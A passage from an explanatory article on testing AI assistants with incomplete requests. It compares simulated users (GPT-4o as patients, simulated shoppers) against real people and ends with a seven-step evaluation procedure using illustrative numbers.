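Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Their success in each scenario bore no relation to that of real participants, so they also failed to predict which medical problems would give people trouble. A developer who relied on the simulations would have overestimated the assistant and looked for its weaknesses in the wrong scenarios.

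The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also reading about symptoms they didn't have, but unlike real patients and managers, they had every necessary fact on the page.

Dai and colleagues got a more favourable result when they checked their simulated shoppers against 75 real people, each thinking of something they had bought on Amazon. Three assistants found the right product 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% with simulated users. But the people only had to answer questions about a product they knew, and didn't have to do anything with the result. The check also couldn't cover the vaguest requests, which produced the 22–32% averages, because people who have already bought something know what it is.

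The design of a simulated user can affect an assistant's score more than the choice of model. When Dai and colleagues removed the step that makes the user's wishes develop gradually, all three assistants' scores rose by at least twice the gap between the best and worst assistants. Simulated users are therefore good for finding faults cheaply and comparing versions of an assistant, as long as the developer doesn't treat the scores as a forecast of how it will do with people.

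### A procedure for testing an assistant

A developer can combine these methods in a modest test. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. Collect about 100 real requests, including some that were complete. For each one, write down what the user finally accepted, which facts decided it, and where the assistant could have learned them. Some facts should be in company files, as in *Era by Eon*, and some requests should propose the wrong solution, as in *XYEval*.
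2. Run every request several times in each of three ways: with all the deciding facts supplied, with the request alone, and with the request plus access to files and a simulated user.
3. Work out how much of the lost performance the assistant recovers. If it succeeds 90% of the time with all the facts, 40% with the request alone and 70% when it can search and ask, it recovers (70 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 60%. With 100 requests, each success rate could be off by about nine points either way.
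4. Read the failures from the third set of runs. Note whether the assistant missed the gap, asked the wrong question, ignored an answer, or understood the task and did it badly. Count unnecessary questions on the complete requests too.
5. Make some simulated users vague, mistaken or unwilling to answer. Unlike the users in VagueBench, some should recognise a tacit goal only after seeing a draft that suggests it.
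6. Give the judges the deciding facts, and weight each mistake by the time or money it would cost the user.
7. Watch 20 or 30 real users work with the assistant on tasks of their own. Check what they leave out, whether they read its warnings, and what they finally send.

The developer should keep the requests and run them again whenever the model changes.
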